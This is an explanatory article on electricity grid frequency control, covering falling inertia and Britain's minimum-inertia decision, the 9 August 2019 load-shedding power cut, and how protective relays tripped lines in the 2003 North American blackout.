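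A market also depends on its forecasts. In the third quarter of 2025, one provider's output forecasts for several Australian wind and solar plants were wrong by about 1.8 GW in total. The market scheduled plants using these forecasts, and the frequency stayed above 50.15 Hz for more than five minutes. AGC was running but did not prevent the excursion, so the incident is a warning about both methods. It ended after the provider detected the error and AEMO replaced the faulty forecasts with its own.

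### Frequency quality in continental Europe

The continental grid has all the layers of control, but its frequency has become less steady. European rules allow the frequency to be outside the 50 mHz range for up to 15,000 minutes a year. ENTSO-E's *Load Frequency Control Annual Report 2025* (2026) puts the total at around 11,000 minutes in both 2021 and 2022. It rose to 15,389 in 2023, the first breach of the target according to Kërçi and colleagues, and was just under the limit in 2024. In 2025 it fell to 13,922, still well above the 2021 level.

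Kërçi and colleagues describe a decline in frequency quality over more than 20 years and attribute it mainly to loose rules on primary control. Most plants in continental Europe need not respond until the frequency deviates by 200 mHz, and only those with a reserve contract respond to small deviations. In Texas, where every plant must respond to deviations beyond 17 mHz, the frequency is steadier, although the grid is about a fifth of the size and has a larger share of inverters. Texas also runs AGC, so the comparison supports stricter primary control more than removing the control layers above it.

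ENTSO-E attributes the 2023 breach to long-lasting deviations, mostly periods of high frequency in the spring, with Bulgaria and France contributing most. Stronger primary control would have made these deviations smaller, but the surplus would still have needed correcting. Secondary and tertiary control are meant to do this and did not do it in time, which could mean that these layers are inadequate or that operators did not use them enough.

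The market also causes deviations, because the frequency jumps or dips when many power stations change output together at the start of a trading period. ENTSO-E's *35rd SO ESC Minutes*, from a meeting with industry representatives, record dips of about 100 mHz on 2 August 2025 and 117 mHz on 1 December, two months after trading had moved to 15-minute units. Australia avoids large steps by using AGC to spread each five-minute dispatch order into a ramp. The proposal by Kërçi and colleagues does not cover this use of AGC, but a grid that switched AGC off entirely would need another way to smooth the steps.

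## Falling grid inertia and the time left to respond

A grid's inertia, the energy stored in its spinning machines, determines how long the automatic reserves have to respond when a power station fails. Engineers measure it in gigavolt-ampere-seconds (GVA.s). One GVA.s is a gigajoule, enough to supply 1 GW for one second.

### How fast the frequency falls

The energy E in a rotating machine is proportional to the square of its speed, and therefore to the square of the frequency f. A 1% drop in frequency releases about 2% of the energy. If the grid suddenly loses an amount of generation ΔP, the machines make up the difference, and their energy falls at the rate ΔP:

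(2E / f) × df/dt = −ΔP

At the moment of the loss, f still has its nominal value f₀. Leaving out the minus sign, the initial rate of change of frequency, or RoCoF, is:

RoCoF = (ΔP × f₀) / (2E)

If a 50 Hz grid with 200 GVA.s of inertia loses 1 GW of generation, the frequency starts to fall at 1 × 50 / 400 = 0.125 Hz/s. With 102 GVA.s, it starts to fall at 0.245 Hz/s. Britain starts load shedding, the automatic disconnection of customers, at 48.8 Hz. If nothing responded and the frequency kept falling at its initial rate, it would reach that level in 9.6 seconds with 200 GVA.s and in 4.9 seconds with 102 GVA.s. By then the machines would have lost less than 5% of their stored energy.

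These times are approximate. Motors draw less power as the frequency falls, which slows the fall, but losing the station also removes its inertia, which speeds the fall up.

An operator does not have time to find out what has failed and bring in replacement power, either before or after the inertia halves. The automatic layer has to stop the fall in frequency in both cases, so halving the inertia reduces only that layer's time to respond.

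A faster reserve can make up for that loss. Suppose a reserve waits d seconds and then rises steadily over r seconds until it matches the lost power. The frequency then stops falling, after a total drop of RoCoF × (d + r/2).

| Stored energy | Initial RoCoF | Time to 48.8 Hz with no response | Drop if the reserve starts at 2 s and is full at 10 s | Drop if it starts at 0.55 s and is full at 1 s |
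|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 GVA.s | 0.125 Hz/s | 9.6 s | 0.75 Hz | 0.10 Hz |
| 102 GVA.s | 0.245 Hz/s | 4.9 s | 1.47 Hz | 0.19 Hz |

With the slower reserve, the frequency of the lower-inertia grid falls below the load-shedding threshold, but with the faster reserve it dips less than that of the higher-inertia grid with the slower one. Real reserves deliver more power as the frequency falls further, so the actual dips would be somewhat deeper.

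### South Australia, 28 September 2016

If the frequency falls fast enough, even load shedding comes too late. On 28 September 2016, a storm brought down transmission lines in South Australia and caused a series of voltage dips. Several wind farms cut their output by 456 MW within seconds, because their protection settings let them ride through only a few dips in quick succession. Power from the neighbouring state of Victoria filled the gap until protection disconnected the line between the two states. South Australia then lost about 900 MW at once, roughly half its supply.

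Published accounts put the fall in frequency at roughly 6 Hz/s, which implies that the remaining generators held less than 4 GVA.s of inertia. At that rate, the frequency would have reached 49 Hz, where Australian load shedding starts, in a sixth of a second. It would have reached 47 Hz, where generators start to disconnect to protect themselves, a third of a second later. A relay has to measure the frequency over several cycles before its breaker opens. If measuring and opening take 0.2 seconds together, the frequency falls another 1.2 Hz before any customers are disconnected. The whole state, about 850,000 customers, lost power. AEMO, the Australian operator, concluded that the frequency had fallen too fast for load shedding to work.

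The state government then required AEMO to limit imports so that frequency would fall no faster than 3 Hz/s if the connection to Victoria were lost. Operators can apply limits like this because they have hours to arrange the flows before anything fails.

### Replacing the spinning machines

Solar panels and batteries have no rotating parts to slow down. A modern wind turbine rotates, but its converter lets the rotor turn at a different speed from the grid, so a fall in grid frequency doesn't draw energy from the blades. Most inverters today are grid-following, meaning they measure the grid's voltage and inject current in step with it. Unless someone programs them to respond, they keep delivering the same power while the frequency falls. Inertia is shrinking because fossil-fuel stations run less, according to the *Operability Strategy Report* from NESO, the British grid operator.

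Keith Bell, a professor of power systems at the University of Strathclyde, argues in *Review of NESO's frequency containment provisions* (2026) that a grid can do without inertia if it can draw quickly enough on any other store of energy that is large enough. Three substitutes are available.

| | What sets it off | Speed | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous condenser | The fall in frequency itself | Immediate | Stores only a few seconds' worth of energy |
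| Grid-forming inverter | A shift in the grid's voltage waveform | A few milliseconds | Its current limit |
| Fast frequency response | A measured deviation in frequency | About a second in Britain | It has to measure first |

A synchronous condenser is essentially a generator without a turbine. It spins in step with the grid, often with a heavy flywheel attached, and slows with the frequency as a power station's generator would. By the RoCoF formula, when frequency falls at 0.5 Hz/s, a condenser storing 4 GVA.s immediately releases 2 × 4 × 0.5 / 50 = 0.08 GW, or 80 MW. That power fades as the frequency levels off, so another source has to replace the missing generation.

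A grid-forming inverter generates its own voltage waveform and holds it steady. If the grid's waveform starts to lag behind, power flows out of the inverter without it having to calculate the frequency. The inverter can imitate a spinning machine as long as it has energy to release and its current is below its limit. A spinning machine can briefly carry several times its normal current, but most inverters can carry only slightly more than their normal current.

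Fast frequency response usually comes from grid-following batteries. Britain's main service is Dynamic Containment, and the last column of the first table gives its slowest permitted times. According to NESO's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Supplementary Report* (2026), a unit must start to respond within 0.55 seconds of measuring a deviation and reach full output within one second if the deviation calls for it. NESO finds that batteries usually respond faster than this. The contracts don't yet specify how a unit should measure frequency, though NESO is working on a standard, so a slow or noisy measurement can add a delay that isn't counted in the 0.55 seconds.

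Grid operators disagree about which substitutes to buy. The SEM Committee (2026), which governs the Irish electricity market, excluded grid-forming technology from its latest purchase of inertia and left it to a separate strategy. Each unit it buys must supply between 0.9 and 4 GVA.s. In Britain, *NESO announces new battery and stability deals targeting $11bn saving* (Pattanaik, 2026) reports contracts in December 2026 for six synchronous condensers and two grid-forming batteries. NESO also buys inertia a year ahead and has opened its first tender for delivery from 2029. NESO (2026) says it dropped a plan for a day-ahead market and is developing an optional mechanism.

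### How Britain sets its minimum

If too little inertia is available, NESO's operators raise it above a minimum, mainly by paying extra power stations to run. Until 2024 the minimum was 140 GVA.s. NESO lowered it to 130 in February 2024 and to 120 that June. It proposed 102 GVA.s in its *Frequency Risk and Control Report* (2025).

NESO expects the largest single failure to grow to 1,800 MW, partly because of the new Hinkley Point C nuclear station, and wants frequency to fall no faster than 0.5 Hz/s. The RoCoF formula then requires 1.8 × 50 / (2 × 0.5) = 90 GVA.s of inertia after the failure. The failure also removes about 12 GVA.s, so the grid needs 102 GVA.s beforehand.

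The limit of 0.5 Hz/s keeps small generators connected. Many have a relay that disconnects them when frequency changes rapidly, because this can mean they have been cut off from the main grid. Most of these relays now trip at 1 Hz/s, after a national programme to change their settings. NESO calculates that a grid with 102 GVA.s of inertia would have to lose 3.3 GW to reach that rate. It expects most small generators would then disconnect and the whole country would lose power. Some relays still have lower settings. Including safety margins, NESO counts 190 MW of generators that trip at 0.5 Hz/s and 126 MW that trip at 0.125 Hz/s, the rate in the 200 GVA.s example.

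NESO simulated a year of possible failures at each level of inertia.

| Minimum inertia | Yearly cost of inertia and frequency response | Frequency below 49.2 Hz | Frequency below 48.8 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 GVA.s | £524m | Once in 7.40 years | Once in 26.09 years |
| 120 GVA.s | £266m | Once in 7.28 years | Once in 25.89 years |
| 110 GVA.s | £198m | Once in 7.25 years | Once in 25.83 years |
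| 102 GVA.s | £170m | Once in 7.24 years | Once in 25.83 years |

The risk barely changes, because at every inertia level NESO buys enough Dynamic Containment to cover the failure of any single unit. Most of the remaining risk comes from several units failing at nearly the same time, and those losses are so large that another 18 GVA.s would rarely help. NESO estimates that the extra Dynamic Containment for going from 120 to 102 GVA.s would cost about £22,000 a year, compared with a saving of £96 million.

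The estimated risk depends far more on how often several units fail together. In its previous report, NESO assumed that a large multiple failure happens once in 20 years. After reviewing the events of 2019 to 2024, it changed this to once in 1.3 years, and the estimated interval between falls below 49.2 Hz shrank from 27 years to about 7. On 14 March 2025, three generating units failed in quick succession, and the grid lost about 1.8 GW. NESO considers this event reassurance that the new assumption is cautious enough. One event cannot establish a yearly rate, but it makes the old assumption look optimistic.

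NESO also proposed to hold 200 MW of Dynamic Containment beyond what single failures require, which would cut the risk of grid frequency falling below 49.2 Hz to once in 23 years for £3.2 million a year. It already held 100 MW of this, which puts the risk at about once in 13 years, so the improvement is smaller than it appears from the table.

### Supporters and doubters

The Electricity Storage Network, a trade body whose response Regen (2025) published, supports 102 GVA.s, arguing that the market for battery response is mature. The battery industry has an interest in this position, since batteries currently supply all of Britain's Dynamic Containment. The grid's performance since 2024 is stronger evidence. From the first reduction to the end of 2024, the frequency never left the statutory range of 49.5 to 50.5 Hz for a minute or more. NESO also found no link between low inertia and a series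 of slow oscillations in Scotland.

Ofgem, the British energy regulator, commissioned Bell to review the proposal. He agrees that inertia can fall without unduly increasing the risk and that the report's general approach is sound, but he criticises NESO for not presenting its evidence clearly enough for others to judge the risk. NESO simulates the country as a single rotating mass with one frequency, but a short circuit can disturb the voltage locally and trip relays in one region even when the national frequency changes little. Bell also asks for evidence that Dynamic Containment works in a wide range of conditions, and for checks on the reliability of controller software and its updates. He questions whether load shedding, the last defence, still works when it disconnects small generators along with customers. He wants NESO to learn from the Iberian blackout of April 2025, although low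 inertia did not cause it.

Other doubters point out that nobody knows exactly how much inertia the grid has. NESO adds up the inertia of the known generators and estimates the rest, which comes from customers' motors and small generators. To make this estimate, it calculates the total inertia after a real failure from the size of the loss and the initial rate at which frequency fell, then subtracts the known machines. For planning, it uses a value that about 95% of past events exceeded. The news site KeyFacts Energy carries the objection that NESO measures inertia in real time only in Scotland and often finds afterwards that it missed the minimum. The blogger Turver, in *NESO Suffers Credibility Outage*, also plots periods below the minimum, but he allows that the data may leave out about 10 GVA.s of contracted machines and that the largest dips may be errors. The breaches are therefore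 uncertain, and a minimum stated to the nearest GVA.s is less precise than it looks.

### What Ofgem decided

By Bell's count, nine of the 15 responses to Ofgem's consultation opposed the reduction. Many respondents thought five weeks was too short for the move from 120 to 102. Ofgem declined to approve the reduction on 12 December 2025. It wrote in its *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Authority Decision* (2025) that it could not form an opinion because NESO had not shown in figures why the proposal struck the right balance between cost and risk. It gave NESO until 31 March 2026 to supply more evidence.

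The delay also led Ofgem to cancel the 2026 edition of a report it had required every year since the power cut of 9 August 2019. NESO needs about six months to write the report and could not have finished that edition before December, three months before the next was due. Ofgem cancelled it on 5 March 2026 in its *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2026 Authority Decision* (2026) and asked for the next edition by 1 April 2027. It saw no material effect on risk, since NESO must follow the last approved policy in the meantime.

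NESO kept its proposal and added evidence. It compared its simulation with the recorded frequency on 14 March 2025, and they matched closely. A consultancy rebuilt the simulation in different software and got the same results. These checks support the model of national frequency but don't address Bell's point about local effects. Ofgem approved the proposal on 28 May 2026, in its *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Authority Decision* (2026). The risk figures were hard to follow across Ofgem's two decisions. In December, Ofgem had given the risk of frequency falling below 49.2 Hz at 120 GVA.s as once in 23 years, but in May it gave the risk as once in 7.3 years.

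The minimum inertia will now fall in two stages, to 110 GVA.s and then to 102, with at least ten weeks of observation at each. NESO chose ten weeks so that every shift team in the control room gets two weeks of experience. Before moving on, it wants to see at least one major disturbance at low inertia, with a RoCoF of 0.125 Hz/s or more, and at least 20 half-hour periods (ten hours in total) of operation in the new range. Ten hours of operation may reveal an immediate problem but cannot test an estimate of a once-in-23-years event. NESO can extend a stage or go back to the previous minimum.

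The minimum was still 120 GVA.s in July 2026, according to Turver. By then NESO faced a dispute about its slower layers. On the hot evening of 23 June, the frequency stayed below its normal operating limit of 49.8 Hz for more than 20 minutes. Whistleblowers alleged that NESO had failed to meet its standards for reserves. Ofgem announced in *Review and investigation of energy system operation during extreme heat* that it had ordered NESO to review the event, including whether NESO had complied with the frequency rules. Extra inertia would not have helped, because spinning machines can cover a shortage of power for only a few seconds.

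## Automatic load shedding and Britain's power cut of 9 August 2019

When a grid's reserves run out, the last automatic defence is to cut off customers until demand falls to what the remaining generators can supply. Britain calls its scheme low frequency demand disconnection. On 9 August 2019 it operated for the first time in eleven years and cut off 1.1 million customers, after a lightning strike of a kind that normally affects no one's supply.

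### How engineers design a shedding scheme

A load shedding scheme assigns a block of customers to each of several frequencies. Relays on the local networks disconnect a block when the grid's frequency falls to the block's setting. The British settings appear in *GB power system disruption on 9 August 2019* (2020), a report by the Energy Emergencies Executive Committee (E3C), through which government, the regulator and the industry plan for emergencies.

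| Stage | Frequency | England and Wales | Southern Scotland | Northern Scotland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.80 Hz | 5% | | |
| 2 | 48.75 Hz | 5% | | |
| 3 | 48.70 Hz | 10% | | |
| 4 | 48.60 Hz | 7.5% | | 10% |
| 5 | 48.50 Hz | 7.5% | 10% | |
| 6 | 48.40 Hz | 7.5% | 10% | 10% |
| 7 | 48.20 Hz | 7.5% | 10% | 10% |
| 8 | 48.00 Hz | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| 9 | 47.80 Hz | 5% | | |
| Total | | 60% | 40% | 40% |

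The top stage must be below any frequency that the reserves should be able to handle, or the scheme would cut people off needlessly. The bottom stage must be above about 47.5 Hz, where generators may start to disconnect. Designers split the demand into blocks that disconnect at different frequencies between these limits, because they cannot know the size of the shortfall in advance. If a grid supplying 29 GW is short by 1 GW and sheds 60% of its demand at once, it has a surplus of more than 16 GW, which is far more dangerous than the original shortfall.

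The spacing of the stages depends on how quickly the relays work. If a relay and its breaker take 0.2 seconds to act and the next stage is 0.05 Hz lower, disconnecting the first block of demand can prevent the second from being disconnected only if the frequency is falling more slowly than 0.25 Hz/s. In a faster fall, several blocks are disconnected almost together. Wider spacing would prevent this, but it would also delay the later blocks. Until 2007 the British stages went down to 47.0 Hz. A review panel was concerned that the lowest ones would act too late in an extreme event, so the industry compressed all nine into a range of 1 Hz.

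The Grid Code, the technical rulebook for the British grid, sets the percentages, and the companies that run the local networks choose which circuits make up each block. Many of the relays are on 33 kV feeders, each of which supplies a whole district, so the companies can rarely exempt an individual building. In 2019 the code did not require them to exempt hospitals or airports. Nobody decides on the day who loses power, and a relay's settings can be wrong for years without anyone noticing. On 9 August a wrongly set relay cut off 23,000 customers in southern Scotland at 48.8 Hz, although the scheme there was not supposed to start until 48.5 Hz.

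### The first 76 seconds

National Grid ESO, which NESO has since replaced, was then the grid operator. The times and losses below come from its *Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019).

| Time | Event | Generation lost so far | Who or what acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16:52:33 | Lightning hits a 400 kV line north of London, and breakers isolate it within 74 milliseconds. Small generators (150 MW) and most of the Hornsea offshore wind farm (737 MW) stop supplying | 887 MW | Relays and control software |
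| 16:52:34 | The steam turbine at Little Barford gas power station trips (244 MW) | 1,131 MW | Station's control system |
| 16:52:34 | More small generators disconnect (350 MW) | 1,481 MW | RoCoF relays |
| 16:52:58 | The frequency stops falling at 49.1 Hz and begins to recover | 1,481 MW | Automatic reserves |
| 16:53:31 | A gas turbine at Little Barford trips (210 MW) | 1,691 MW | Station protection |
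| 16:53:49 | The frequency reaches 48.8 Hz, and the first stage of load shedding cuts off 1.1 million customers | 1,691 MW | Shedding relays |
| 16:53:58 | The second gas turbine at Little Barford trips (187 MW) | 1,878 MW | Station staff |
| 16:57:15 | The frequency is back at 50 Hz | | Reserves and control room |
| 16:58 to 17:16 | Local networks receive instructions to reconnect customers | | Control room |
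| 17:37 | The last customers have power again | | Local networks |

The totals leave out several hundred megawatts that nobody could measure directly, including about 200 MW that vanished when the frequency passed 49 Hz.

The Hornsea wind farm should have kept running through the lightning strike. Instead, the brief dip in voltage set off a poorly damped oscillation between the turbines' controllers and the rest of the wind farm's network, and the turbines shut themselves down. The manufacturer had written a software update to improve the damping. The owner, Ørsted, had planned to install it a few days later, because simulations predicted trouble at the wind farm's full output of 1,200 MW. The wind farm was producing 799 MW when the turbines shut down, and Ørsted installed the update the next day.

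At Little Barford, the steam turbine tripped because three of its speed sensors gave conflicting readings. Steam that should have bypassed the turbine then built up pressure until one gas turbine tripped automatically and the staff shut down the other. Nobody has established why the readings conflicted.

### What the control room did

Only relays and automatic reserves acted in time to affect whether customers lost power. The control room ordered 400 MW from standby power stations within the first minute or so. In *An Analysis of the August 9th 2019 GB Transmission System Frequency Incident*, MacIver, Bell and Nedd (2021) reconstruct the grid's output second by second and find that this extra power began arriving about 80 seconds after the strike. The shedding relays had already acted at 76 seconds. The standby stations responded well within the 20 minutes their contracts allowed, but a manual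 order would have had to go out almost immediately to make a difference.

Over the next few minutes the control room ordered 1,240 MW in total, which restored the frequency and began to replace the used reserves. The local networks told its engineers which customers had lost power, and the first report came at 16:56. Most of the work after that was done by telephone. National Grid ESO concedes that some networks rang the wrong control room and that its own spoken instructions did not follow the agreed wording, though the networks understood them.

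Under the Grid Code, a local network operator must not reconnect customers after load shedding until the system operator instructs it to. Each reconnection adds demand, and if the reserves have not recovered, the frequency may fall again and trigger another stage of load shedding. The local operator can measure the frequency but does not know how much reserve is left.

Two networks belonging to UK Power Networks broke this rule. According to National Grid ESO's figures, the eastern network finished reconnecting customers at 16:56, before the frequency was back at 50 Hz and two minutes before any network was instructed to reconnect. Ofgem's *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020) attributes the early reconnection to how the company had configured its operational systems, which suggests that nobody decided on it at the time. The grid recovered, but Ofgem concluded that the reconnection could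 have jeopardised the recovery. The two networks paid £1.5 million into a fund for energy consumers.

### Loss-of-mains relays on small generators

Small generators connected to local networks made the shortfall much worse. Loss-of-mains relays disconnect these generators when they are cut off from the main grid, because they might otherwise keep a line live that repair crews believe is dead. One kind, the RoCoF relay, trips when the frequency changes too quickly, and many were still set at 0.125 Hz/s in 2019. Another kind, the vector shift relay, trips when the angle of the local voltage waveform jumps by more than about six degrees. A large disturbance on the main grid can produce the same readings as a local disconnection, causing relays across a wide area to disconnect healthy generators.

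National Grid ESO knew about this risk and had limited the largest source of power that day, a group of generators near Saltend, to 969 MW so that its failure would not trip the RoCoF relays. With 210 GVA.s of inertia, the RoCoF formula gives 0.125 Hz/s for a sudden loss of 1,050 MW. Hornsea and the steam turbine together lost 981 MW, but vector shift relays disconnected another 150 MW, which took the total above 1,050 MW. The RoCoF relays then disconnected at least 350 MW more.

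MacIver and colleagues tested this in a simulation that, like NESO's, used a single national frequency. They adjusted the uncertain quantities until the simulated frequency closely matched the recorded one, then changed one condition at a time. With no vector shift relays, the RoCoF relays did not trip either, and the frequency never fell below 49.5 Hz, even though all three units at Little Barford still failed. This suggests that the small loss caused by vector shift relays, which engineers expected after a lightning strike, turned an ordinary disturbance into a power cut.

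More small generators tripped as the frequency fell below 49 Hz. The industry had recommended lower settings after a similar incident in 2008, but these became mandatory for small generators only in 2019. Ofgem also heard that manufacturers had built limits into the control systems of some generators without the knowledge of the owners or the local networks. It estimates the total loss of small generation at 1,300 to 1,500 MW, which may exceed the loss from large power stations. The range is wide because most local networks recorded output only every half hour, and the event lasted less than five minutes.

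### Whether the reserves were large enough

National Grid ESO held reserves to cover a loss of 1,000 MW, the largest single failure it expected. It points out that on 1 July 2019, in similar conditions, a cable from Belgium tripped while importing that amount and the frequency stayed above 49.5 Hz. The reserves were therefore adequate for a loss of that size. The security standard did not require cover for two large stations failing together. National Grid ESO did not think it had to cover the small generators that the same fault would disconnect, and its policy was to include them only in bad weather or when it was economic. Ofgem found that on the afternoon of 9 August a fault on one double line near Saltend could have removed at least 1,600 MW, including small generators, and caused a similar power cut.

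The reserves also delivered less than their owners had contracted to supply. Ofgem puts the shortfall at 17% for the reserve due within 10 seconds and 14% for the reserve due within 30 seconds. It does not believe full delivery would have prevented the disconnection, but in a simulation by MacIver and colleagues, full delivery adds about 260 MW and keeps the frequency above 49 Hz throughout, preventing the later trips and the load shedding. In the simulation, an extra 120 MW is just enough to prevent load shedding, with the frequency falling to a minimum of 48.87 Hz.

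Ofgem's report gives no calculation to counter theirs, so their argument is stronger, although it depends on a model they fitted to the event. Perfect delivery may also be the wrong comparison, because National Grid ESO plans on receiving 90% of what it buys. Delivery at 90% would have provided about 126 MW more than the simulation suggests it got, which is close to the case that only just avoided shedding.

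E3C wanted the industry to compare the cost of larger reserves with the cost of rare power cuts. It counted one comparable event in the previous 25 years and put the annual cost of frequency response and reserve at more than £270 million.

### How much demand the scheme removed

The local networks reported disconnecting 931 MW of demand, and Ofgem later put the figure at 892 MW. Both are below the 5% that the first stage specifies, partly because that percentage refers to demand at the winter peak and the same circuits carry less in August. Some relays also did not trip, because the frequency only just reached 48.8 Hz and the Grid Code allows a small margin of error.

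The relief to the grid was much smaller still. National Grid ESO estimated a net reduction of 350 MW, and MacIver and colleagues estimated 330 MW. The most likely explanation is that the disconnected circuits also carried 550 to 600 MW of small generation, so the scheme removed roughly two megawatts of supply for every three megawatts of demand. Disconnecting a circuit whose solar panels and wind turbines produce more than its customers use would make the shortage worse.

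The first stage was enough this time because the remaining shortfall was small. MacIver and colleagues calculate that if demand had really fallen by 931 MW, the frequency would have quickly risen back above 49.5 Hz, without operators spending minutes issuing manual orders. Ofgem also found that the scheme had disconnected some of the companies providing reserves, which partly disabled the layer of defence meant to act before it.

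In a short 2017 report, National Grid ESO concluded that the growth of small generation was probably making load shedding less effective. It recommended a further review, but the scheme had not changed by 2019.

### Trains, hospitals and an oil refinery

Most of the disruption that evening came from equipment that the load shedding scheme did not disconnect. About 60 trains on the lines into King's Cross and St Pancras shut down automatically when the frequency fell below 49 Hz, although the overhead wires were still live. Drivers could restart about half of them in ten minutes by rebooting. The rest had newer software that prevented a restart until a technician arrived with a laptop. National Grid ESO counts 30 such trains and Ofgem counts 22. These trains blocked the lines for hours, and the railway cancelled 371 services.

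The main standard for train power supplies sets a lower limit of 47 Hz, but an accompanying note allowed trains to disconnect at 49 Hz. Leaving the restart to a person works well in a control room, but on 9 August that person had to travel to a train that was blocking the track.

The shedding relays cut power to two hospitals, Newcastle airport, a water treatment works and a railway line on Merseyside. Standby generators started at the hospitals and the airport. Some water pumps failed to switch to back-up power, and about 3,000 customers had low water pressure. The airport had never registered as a protected site, and applied three days after the power cut. An oil refinery that was not on the shedding list was shut down by its own protection system and took several weeks to resume full operation.

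### The investigations and changes since

Ofgem found no breach of obligations by National Grid ESO that caused the power cut, but it criticised how the company estimated inertia, checked the delivery of reserves and tested new power stations. For example, the company had relied largely on Hornsea's own certification. The owners of Hornsea and Little Barford each paid £4.5 million into the consumer fund. Ofgem set out nine actions, including a review of the security standard and a fundamental review of load shedding.

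The relays on small generators changed fastest. The national programme to change their settings began three months before the power cut. By July 2020 it had altered more than 4,000 installations, with a combined capacity of almost 8 GW out of an estimated 11 GW at risk.

Load shedding has been harder to reform. Moving the relays from 33 kV to 11 kV circuits is the obvious remedy, because each relay would disconnect fewer customers and companies could more easily avoid generators and hospitals. Ofgem considered it generally unfeasible to isolate particular sites with the existing equipment. Bell (2020), in *What happened on August 9th*, doubted that this was so difficult with modern communications, and asked how much consumers would pay for a better-targeted system that operates so rarely. In its *ENWL027* project, which ran from June 2021 to January 2023, Electricity North West aimed to shed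 load at smaller substations using relays it had already installed.

More than five years after the power cut, a national version of this change was still a proposal. At a forum run by NESO, Thomas West of the local network operator National Grid Electricity Distribution presented an amendment to the Grid Code. It would protect essential sites designated in advance and disconnect customers at lower voltages instead of at the large substations that supply whole districts. Another proposed amendment would add a protocol for rotating disconnections, in the same part of the code. NESO scheduled a consultation on it from 3 December 2025 to 12 January 2026. Rotation is useful in a shortage that lasts for hours, when people have time to decide who should lose power next.

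## Protective relays and the time they leave to operators

When lightning struck the line north of London on 9 August 2019, circuit breakers isolated it within 74 milliseconds. Protective relays, which measure current or voltage and open a breaker when a reading crosses a set threshold, triggered them automatically. An operator normally learns of a short circuit only after it is over. But relays can also trip a healthy line that is carrying too much power, and an operator could often solve that problem if the line stayed in service for a few more minutes.

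### How relays detect a fault

A fault is a short circuit, such as one through a tree touching a wire. The current rises to several times its normal value and the voltage nearby collapses. Breakers have to interrupt the current at once because it can destroy equipment. Generators near the fault also can't deliver their power, so they speed up and may fall out of step with the rest of the grid.

An overcurrent relay measures only current and trips when it exceeds a setting, usually after a delay that shortens as the current grows. One standard curve gives the delay in seconds as:

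t = M × 0.14 / ((I / Iₛ)^0.02 − 1)

Here I is the measured current, Iₛ is the setting and M is a multiplier that the engineer chooses. With M = 0.1, a current of ten times the setting trips the relay in 0.3 seconds. If the next relay towards the power source has a multiplier of 0.2, it waits 0.6 seconds at the same current, so the relay nearest the fault acts first and the fewest customers lose power. A current only 30% above the setting still trips the first relay in under three seconds, so engineers must set Iₛ well above the largest load they expect.

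A differential relay compares the current entering a piece of equipment with the current leaving it. Any difference must be flowing into a fault inside the equipment. The relay needs no delay because faults elsewhere and overloads, however heavy, leave the two currents equal. But it provides no backup for neighbouring equipment, and on a long line it needs a communications link between the two ends.

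A distance relay, or impedance relay, divides the voltage by the current. The result is lower when the fault is closer because there is less wire between the fault and the relay. The relay can therefore use measurements at one end of the line to estimate the distance to the fault. *August 14th Blackout* (2004), the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's report on the 2003 North American blackout, describes the relay's three zones.

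| Zone | Reach | Delay before tripping |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% of the relay's own line | None |
| 2 | The whole line and slightly beyond | Slight |
| 3 | Well beyond the end of the line | 1 to 2 seconds |

Engineers stop zone 1 short of the far end because a small measurement error could otherwise trip the line for a fault on the next line. Zone 3 is a backup in case the protection further along fails.

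### A fault timed in milliseconds

Suppose a grid has three substations in a row, A, B and C, with power stations beyond A and C. A short circuit occurs halfway along the line from B to C. In this example, a relay takes 20 milliseconds to recognise a fault, and a breaker takes 50 milliseconds to interrupt the current.

The fault is in zone 1 for the relays at both ends of the line, so both breakers have opened by 70 milliseconds. The relay at A, which protects the line from A to B, also detects the fault in its zone 3 and starts a 1,500-millisecond timer. The timer resets when the fault disappears, and the line from A to B stays in service.

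If the breaker at B sticks, a separate breaker-failure relay takes over. It starts a 180-millisecond timer when the first trip signal goes out, detects that current is still flowing, and trips the neighbouring breakers at B at 200 milliseconds. If the battery that powers the relays at B is dead, they can't operate, and the relay at A has to clear the fault.

| What fails | What clears the fault | Time to clear |
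|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Breakers at both ends of the faulted line | 70 ms |
| One breaker at B | Neighbouring breakers at B | 250 ms |
| All protection at B | Breaker at A, on zone 3 | 1,570 ms |

Each backup disconnects more of the grid than the device it replaces, so it must not act too early. This also limits how short the zone 2 delay can be. The relay at B may be unable to distinguish a fault just past C from one at the end of its own line. Protection at C would clear that fault within 250 milliseconds even with a stuck breaker, and the relay at B needs perhaps another 30 milliseconds to reset. A zone 2 delay of 400 milliseconds, which would send a trip signal at 420 milliseconds, leaves a margin of 140 milliseconds. With a delay of 200 milliseconds, the relay at B would trip its healthy line before the protection at C had finished.

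### Why an overload can look like a fault

An overloaded line is sound but carries too much current. Over minutes, the wire heats up, expands and sags, and may eventually touch something. In 2003, one Ohio line carried 160% to 180% of its normal rating for 20 minutes before it tripped. Operators can sometimes relieve a line in that time.

A distance relay can trip an overloaded line before operators have time to act. On a 345 kV line the voltage between each wire and the ground is 199 kV, so at a current of 1,000 amperes the relay measures 199 ohms. Suppose its zone 3 extends to 100 ohms and the line can carry 1,500 amperes for four hours. If other lines fail, the current might rise to 1,900 amperes while the voltage sags to 90%. The relay then measures 94 ohms, which is inside zone 3, and it trips the line a second or two later.

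The example ignores the angle between voltage and current. Real distance relays usually reach less far for ordinary load than for a fault, which prevents many such trips. This works less well when the line carries a lot of reactive power, which supports voltage but does no useful work, because the load then looks more like a fault. The two are hard to tell apart, so researchers have tried training relays with machine learning.

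### The blackout of 14 August 2003

The trouble began in northeast Ohio an hour before the blackout, when several 345 kV lines in the utility FirstEnergy's area sagged into trees that the company had not trimmed. The faults were real, so the lines tripped as they should have, and their power moved to other lines.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 15:05 | Lines in northeast Ohio start to trip |
| 16:05:57 | The Sammis-Star line trips on zone 3 |
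| 16:08:59 to 16:09:06 | Two more 345 kV lines trip, cutting routes into northern Ohio |
| 16:10:36 | Lines in Michigan start to trip, tenths of a second apart |
| 16:10:38.6 | Northern Ohio loses its last 345 kV line to the east, and power surges into Michigan through Ontario |
| 16:13 | The cascade is over |

The Sammis-Star line was above its emergency rating, the voltage was low, and the reactive flow was almost ten times what it had been earlier in the day. Together these put the relay's measurement inside zone 3, although there was no fault on or near the line. Over the next five minutes, another thirteen important lines tripped on zone 3, including some in Michigan whose zone 2 relays had very long reaches and no deliberate delay.

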